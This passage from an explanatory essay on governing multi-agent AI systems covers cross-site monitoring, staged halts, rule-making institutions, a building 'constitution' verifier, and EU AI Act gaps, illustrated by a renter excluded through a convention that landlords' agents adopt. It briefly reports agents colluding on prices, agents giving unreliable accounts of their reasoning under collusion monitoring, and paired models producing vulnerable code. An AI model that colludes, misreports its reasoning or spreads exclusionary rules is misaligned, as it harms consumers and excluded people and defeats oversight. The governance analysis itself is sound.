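An owner can observe its own agents, and a platform can observe what happens on its site. If households' agents switch electricity supplier through three comparison sites, each site has data on only some of the switches. Every minute, the sites could report the number of switches to each supplier to an independent monitor. The combined counts would show how many switches were happening and whether they were going to the same supplier, without naming any household.

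The other measures require more sensitive data. To calculate concentration, the monitor would have to recognise the same principal on all three sites, perhaps through a shared pseudonym. An interaction graph needs records of who dealt with whom, which could expose a firm's suppliers and customers. The sites could share only totals at first and release detailed records if they looked abnormal, but a group that formed slowly might never produce an abnormal total.

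Competitors sometimes agree to share limited data. In a 2025 trial described by Reid and colleagues, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns, rather than customer records, through Swift, the interbank payment messaging network. All the banks stood to gain from catching fraudsters. But sellers profit when their agents keep prices high, so Reid and colleagues argue that shared rules must make monitoring compulsory in such cases.

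The monitor should also avoid sending live market data back to the sellers. In Keppo and colleagues' pricing game, agents colluded less when they had unequal access to such data, so sharing data collected to detect collusion could make collusion easier.

In open environments, nobody is in a position to collect the data. Organisations could volunteer partial records, and statistical methods could estimate the rest, but Reid and colleagues say these methods are at an early stage. A monitor that detected a spreading failure would still need the legal power to make several operators stop their agents at once.

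### What happens to people when agents stop

A half-hour pause could matter a great deal to a patient whose assistant is ordering insulin, though it hardly matters to a household changing electricity supplier. Tomašev and colleagues would exempt essential activity even from a system-wide pause, so someone has to decide in advance what counts as essential. An operator can't leave that decision to the agents, because each principal would have a reason to call its own request essential.

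Stopping agents halfway through a task can leave people worse off than if the agents had never started. For example, a traveller could be left without a room if an assistant is stopped after cancelling the old hotel booking but before making the new one. A safer halt would block new commitments while letting agents finish bookings, refunds and cancellations already under way. It would also have to reach every sub-agent. Reid and colleagues recommend that a supervising agent pass the shutdown signal on to its sub-agents, and that each sub-agent have a time limit in case the signal never arrives.

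People then have to take over some of the work. If all 1,000 of the clinic's patients phone instead, two receptionists spending three minutes on each call need 25 hours to answer them. Staff may also have forgotten how to do work that agents normally handle. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some decisions for people so that they keep their skills. This costs money every day but makes a halt less disruptive.

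Restarting can cause a second emergency. After a 30-minute halt, the comparison site would have about 3,000 delayed switches. If every assistant returned in the same minute, they would trigger the circuit breaker again. Spreading the backlog evenly over the next half hour would keep the site at about 200 switches a minute, including new ones, which is below even the lowest threshold. Each assistant should recheck its instructions before it acts, because its household may have chosen a supplier by phone during the pause.

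## Who should make the rules, and who can challenge them?

Somebody needs the authority to set a circuit breaker, decide whose orders are essential and tell every owner to stop. A principal's authority over its own agent is the easier part. Baronchelli, writing in November 2026, describes it in terms from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), where the "actor" acts for another person, the "author", who owns the act. If a landlord authorises an agent to choose a tenant, the agent is the actor, the landlord is the author, and the choice binds the landlord.

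When thousands of agents deal with one another, they settle on going prices, standard terms and ideas of what counts as a serious offer. The difficulty is that nobody authorised these shared terms, even though someone authorised each bargain. Baronchelli gives an example from 2011, when two booksellers' pricing programs tracked each other's prices until a biology book on Amazon cost more than $23 million. That price was obviously absurd, but most terms that agents settle on would look reasonable.

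Suppose Nora earns enough to rent a flat but recently took six months off work to care for her mother. Landlords in her city use agents to draw up shortlists, and at first 40% of these agents reject anyone with a recent gap in employment. The agents can see whom the others shortlist, and the practice spreads, as conventions did in the naming game, until 95% of them follow it, though no landlord asked for it. If Nora applies for ten flats, the chance that all ten agents reject her because of the gap rises from about 1 in 10,000 to about 60%.

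### One authority or a few platforms

Hobbes's remedy for disorder was a single sovereign. The best argument for a single authority over agents is that it could change a rule everywhere at once. Nearly all the landlords' agents share the rule that excludes Nora, so one landlord who drops it changes almost nothing. A single authority could also settle conflicts between platforms and halt agents in an emergency.

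A sovereign could also impose its mistakes on everyone. If it made the rule on employment gaps compulsory, Nora would lose even the 5% of landlords who might still consider her, and she would have to complain to the body that made the rule. Hobbes would not have given her an independent body to appeal to. According to the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, he compared corporations that exercised their own judgement to worms in a person's entrails. When agents deal across borders, no sovereign has power over all of them.

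Baronchelli instead expects a few platforms to act as smaller sovereigns, each governing its own agents tightly. Platforms are well placed to do this because they hold the records, control which agents can trade, and can change rules quickly. With several platforms, a bad rule on one need not spread to the rest.

However, the landlords are the platform's customers, and Nora may not be. If she dislikes a rule, she can't switch platforms, because she has to apply where the flats are listed. A platform that dropped the rule might also lose landlords to one that kept it. Disputes between platforms are even harder to settle. If Nora's assistant runs on one platform and the landlord's agent on another, each platform can blame the other for a lost document, and Baronchelli warns that nobody will be able to decide which is right.

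### Separate powers and democratic control

Baronchelli prefers to divide powers among different institutions, as markets do. During the Flash Crash, for example, the Chicago exchange could pause trading within seconds, while regulators investigated for months and later tightened the limits. For rental agents, a regulator could write the rules, platforms could enforce them and an independent tribunal could hear complaints, so that no institution would judge its own work.

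Dividing power among institutions can leave problems that none of them handles, as happened when the pause in Chicago left individual shares falling. If Nora complains to the platform, it might refer her to the regulator, which might reply that it does not handle individual applications. Software can solve part of this problem. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a separation of powers for economies of agents, with enforcement built into the infrastructure the agents run on. This makes rules harder to ignore, but someone still has to decide whether they are good rules.

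Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) argue in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* that people should keep control of the rules. They want humans to define and record agents' goals and lead the audits, and members of the public to help design rules through local experiments. They warn against answering every problem with another layer of automated controllers, because this leaves people less and less to decide. The strongest argument for democratic control is that an arrangement that consults only principals leaves out Nora, who is not the principal of any landlord's agent.

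She could still lose the vote. If 8% of renters have a gap in employment, the other 92% may not object to a rule that moves them up the shortlist. Democratic decisions also need someone to carry them out. Schneider's *Constitutional agents for online governance* describes Social.coop, a social media server run by its members, where the technical team is supposed to implement what the community decides but sometimes does so very slowly or not at all. One remedy Schneider discusses, modular politics, gives an administrator's powers to a software platform underneath the community, so members' decisions take effect automatically. People still make the decisions, which answers part of Almeida and colleagues' worry about automation, but a bad decision would take effect just as quickly.

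These answers can be combined. The people affected could choose the aims, as Törnberg proposes for research agents, while platforms enforce the rules and an independent body hears complaints. Dividing powers this way could leave gaps, depending on the details.

### A constitution for a building

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) proposes a constitution for the AI agents in an office building. The constitution is a set of machine-readable rules that bind every agent in the building, regardless of who made the agent. Some of the rules are entrenched, meaning they are harder to change than ordinary ones.

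| Rule | How to change it | How it is enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied rooms never exceed 28°C | Notice, consent from every class of party, and a human's approval | Software blocks the command |
| The cooling plant stays within its safe range | The same | Software blocks the command |
| Power use stays below the grid connection's limit | The same | Software blocks the command |
| Carbon emissions from running the building stay within a budget | The same | Audits, with sanctions up to exclusion |
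| Rooms stay between 21°C and 26°C in summer | Logged consent from the parties it binds | Software blocks the command |

The software, called the verifier, is a simulation of the building that is independent of the agents. Every command has to pass through it before reaching the equipment. Ghoroghi describes one summer afternoon. At 13:20, the electricity grid's agent offers to pay the building to use 120 kilowatts less between 14:00 and 16:00, and needs an answer within 60 seconds. The building operator's agent proposes to save 150 kilowatts by cooling the building less, because a larger saving earns a larger payment. The occupants' agent can relax the ordinary temperature limit by one degree for such events, and agrees to 27°C.

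The verifier predicts that the top floor will reach 27.5°C, which is already too warm. Its predictions can be off by one degree, and it must plan for the worst case, 28.5°C. That would break the entrenched limit, so the verifier blocks the command and returns its reasons. The operator's agent then proposes to cool the building in advance and save only 120 kilowatts. The prediction falls to 26.9°C and the worst case to 27.9°C, and the verifier approves the plan 47 seconds after the grid's request.

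Whether the verifier blocks a plan can depend on the size of the margin. Ghoroghi uses a one-degree margin as an illustration and says real margins are commonly larger. With a margin of 1.2 degrees, the verifier would have blocked the second plan too. An operator that thinks the verifier is wrong can therefore appeal to an independent audit institution, where humans decide the case using the verifier's record of past errors to help them. If the verifier was at fault, the operator receives compensation.

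It is much less clear how occupants can bring a challenge. An agent represents them, but Ghoroghi acknowledges that they may not have commissioned it. Suppose a faulty sensor lets the top floor reach 29°C. The log would contain both the prediction and the measured result, and an occupant who could obtain it would have good evidence. But Ghoroghi leaves open how people can seek redress when the verifier wrongly exposes them to harm, and who should choose the 28°C limit, which he calls a political choice. An occupant with a heart condition who wanted to lower the limit to 27°C would need the operator's consent, because entrenchment protects a rule just as firmly when it is too weak.

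The proposal does include a procedure for changing the rules and a way to appeal, both of which the governance graph for the Cournot market lacked. The proposal is a research agenda, and Ghoroghi says these questions need answers before anyone uses it in an occupied building.

A rental platform could copy part of the design by holding back each rejection until the agent had stated the rule behind it, and by blocking rejections that broke an entrenched rule. But a sensor can't measure fairness the way it can measure temperature, and a landlord who disliked the verifier could advertise the flat somewhere else.

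### What the EU AI Act covers

Public regulators could impose rules on every platform. The EU AI Act is the obvious basis for such rules, but it only partly covers interactions between agents, as Nugteren explains in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*. Nugteren works on responsible AI at Microsoft and wrote the brief as a fellow at Mila, a Canadian AI institute.

| Part of the Act | Duty | The gap when agents have different owners |
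|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | Providers of the general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must assess and reduce those risks | The tests examine one model at a time |
| Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems must analyse foreseeable risks | No provider can test its system with every agent it might meet |
| Article 50 | People must learn that they are dealing with an AI system | They need not learn that several agents shaped the result |
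| Article 72(2) | Providers of high-risk systems must analyse how these interact with other systems | Providers have no mechanism for combining their findings |
| Articles 55 and 73 | Providers must report serious incidents | Model providers and system providers report to different authorities, and each reports only what it saw |

The duties for general-purpose models come closest to covering groups of agents. The accompanying code of practice lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies that providers should evaluate, and calls for techniques that make groups of agents safer. But a provider can meet these duties by testing whether its own model tends to collude, without testing how it interacts with competitors' models.

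Nugteren cites a study of adversaries who deliberately combine safe models. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% with either model alone. This is good evidence that testing models separately can miss a danger, but it does not show how often the danger would arise by accident.

In May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines that would close one loophole by assessing linked agents as a single system if they together serve a high-risk purpose, such as deciding who gets a loan. This would not help Nora, because the landlords' agents have separate owners and the Act does not list choosing private tenants as a high-risk use. The duties for high-risk systems also do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

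Some researchers want any sufficiently autonomous agent to count as high-risk. That would improve testing of each landlord's agent, but the agents could all pass and still collectively exclude Nora. An essay in Social Europe compares the Act with bank regulation before the financial crisis, when supervisors examined individual banks and neglected the system they formed. Nugteren addresses this problem more directly by recommending shared test environments for agents from several providers, verifiable identifiers, and logs that let investigators reconstruct an interaction.

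### Measures outside Europe

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) described agent governance as "in its infancy". Official bodies have since paid more attention to groups of agents, mostly through guidance and research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists several examples. NIST's request for information on agent security treats threats from multiple agents as a separate category, and Singapore's framework for agentic AI warns of failures that spread from agent to agent. A report by China's standards committee TC260 names deadlock between conflicting agents and resource overload, which is what happened at the clinic, but none of these documents gives Nora any rights.

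China also has binding rules. It has updated its generative AI regulations to cover human-like AI and the open-source agent OpenClaw, according to *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). Rules for a type of product can make each agent safer, but they do not by themselves govern what a population of agents settles on.

The US Congress has passed no general AI safety law, and Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* explains why passing one remains difficult after the November 2026 elections. Supporters could probably find the 60 Senate votes needed to pass a strong bill, but the president could veto it, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as mandatory incident reports and "kill switches", may attract enough support. An incident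 report might capture a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but if a rental market quietly excludes people with employment gaps, there may never be an incident that anyone thinks to report.

International law is no further along. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* suggests building on the Council of Europe's AI treaty and the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 launched in 2023 and the OECD supports, but says new versions of both would have to develop principles for multi-agent systems. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency. The commentary it summarises, by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, proposes that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil admit AI companies to their combined markets only after safety tests and independent audits.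 The plan is aimed at the most powerful models, but control over market access gives these countries leverage, and they could use it to require tests of agents in groups as well.

### Five areas for action

The most specific agenda for populations of agents came out of a workshop in Paris, where the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution brought together 40 experts in 2026. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* presents the resulting memo and its five areas for action:

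- Identify: standard agent IDs and registries of models, so that investigators can trace an outcome to those responsible.
- Evaluate: tests of how agents behave with other agents, including whether they collude, come into conflict or give in to hostile influence.
- Monitor: continuous observation, with automatic containment that works at the agents' speed.
- Report: ways to identify and report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
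- Incentivise: liability, insurance and purchasing standards that reward responsible behaviour.

The first four would produce much of the evidence that Nora lacks, and the fifth would give companies a reason to act on it. But none of the five would give her a procedure for getting the rule changed. The Foundation also left for later the question of which tasks should fall to governments, companies and researchers. A September seminar, Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), took up that question.

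The Foundation's announcement gives no figures for the thresholds in the memo's title. Its earlier *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* explains that a threshold is useful only if regulators can see how close a system is to it, which means measuring groups of agents as well as each model. For rental agents, a regulator could start a review when half of the agents in a city reject applicants for the same reason. That would catch the rule on employment gaps well before it reached 95%, but regulators would also spend time reviewing sensible common rules, such as checking that an applicant can pay the rent.

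### Where can Nora complain?

Nora has several options in late 2026, depending on where she lives.

| Route | What she might gain | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the landlord | A second look at her application | The flat may already be gone, and other landlords keep the rule |
| Ask the platform | A change for all the agents it runs | It has no power over agents elsewhere |
| Use data-protection law | In the EU, human review of some important decisions made entirely by software | The reviewer may apply the same rule |
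| Use discrimination law | An order against a rule that unfairly excludes a protected group | She needs figures from many landlords |
| Sue for compensation | Money, if someone was careless | Each landlord can say that its own agent made an ordinary choice |

Discrimination law may be her best chance if most people who leave work to care for relatives are women, because many countries prohibit neutral rules that put one sex at a particular disadvantage without good reason. It may not help other groups at all, such as people who took time off to retrain. Competition law is unlikely to help because the landlords made no agreement.

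A claim for compensation raises the question that Arbel and colleagues put first, "Which AI Did It?" Nugteren cites research in which the best AI system correctly identified the agent responsible for a failed task only 53.5% of the time, and the faulty step 14.2% of the time. Nora's case is harder because there may be no faulty step. Each agent correctly recorded a gap in her employment and did what most of the others were doing.

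First, she lacks evidence that the rule is widespread. Asking agents for their reasons would help, but their explanations may be unreliable, as researchers found when they tried to detect collusion by reading agents' reasoning. A regulator could test the market by sending each of 200 landlords two invented applications that differ only in the employment gap. If the applicant without a gap got 120 viewings and the one with a gap got six, the regulator would have strong evidence of the rule's effect without knowing how it arose. The regulator would need legal permission to send false applications, and would have to send few enough not to crowd out real tenants.

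The second gap is that nobody can act on this evidence across all the platforms. Nora can challenge each landlord's decision, but nobody is accountable for the rule the landlords share. An independent body could hear one complaint on behalf of everyone the rule affects, and order all the platforms to suspend the rule while the landlords defend it.

Landlords might have a good reason to reject applicants with an employment gap. Suppose 6% of tenants with a gap fall behind on the rent, compared with 4% of other tenants. Replacing 100 applicants who have a gap with 100 who don't would then prevent two cases of arrears, but 94 people who would have paid on time would lose a chance of a home. Each landlord still gains a little from the rule, because every flat has plenty of other applicants. People accountable to both tenants and landlords should decide whether preventing two cases of arrears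 justifies those 94 exclusions, because that is a judgement about fairness. They might choose a compromise, such as letting landlords ask for a guarantor instead of rejecting the applicant.

A remedy also has to arrive in time, because flats may be let within days and a hearing can take months. The independent body could order platforms to reconsider applicants for the next available flats as soon as it suspends the rule, and decide on compensation later. If it then upheld the rule, landlords would have borne a slightly higher risk in the meantime, so the body would also have to decide who covers any unpaid rent.
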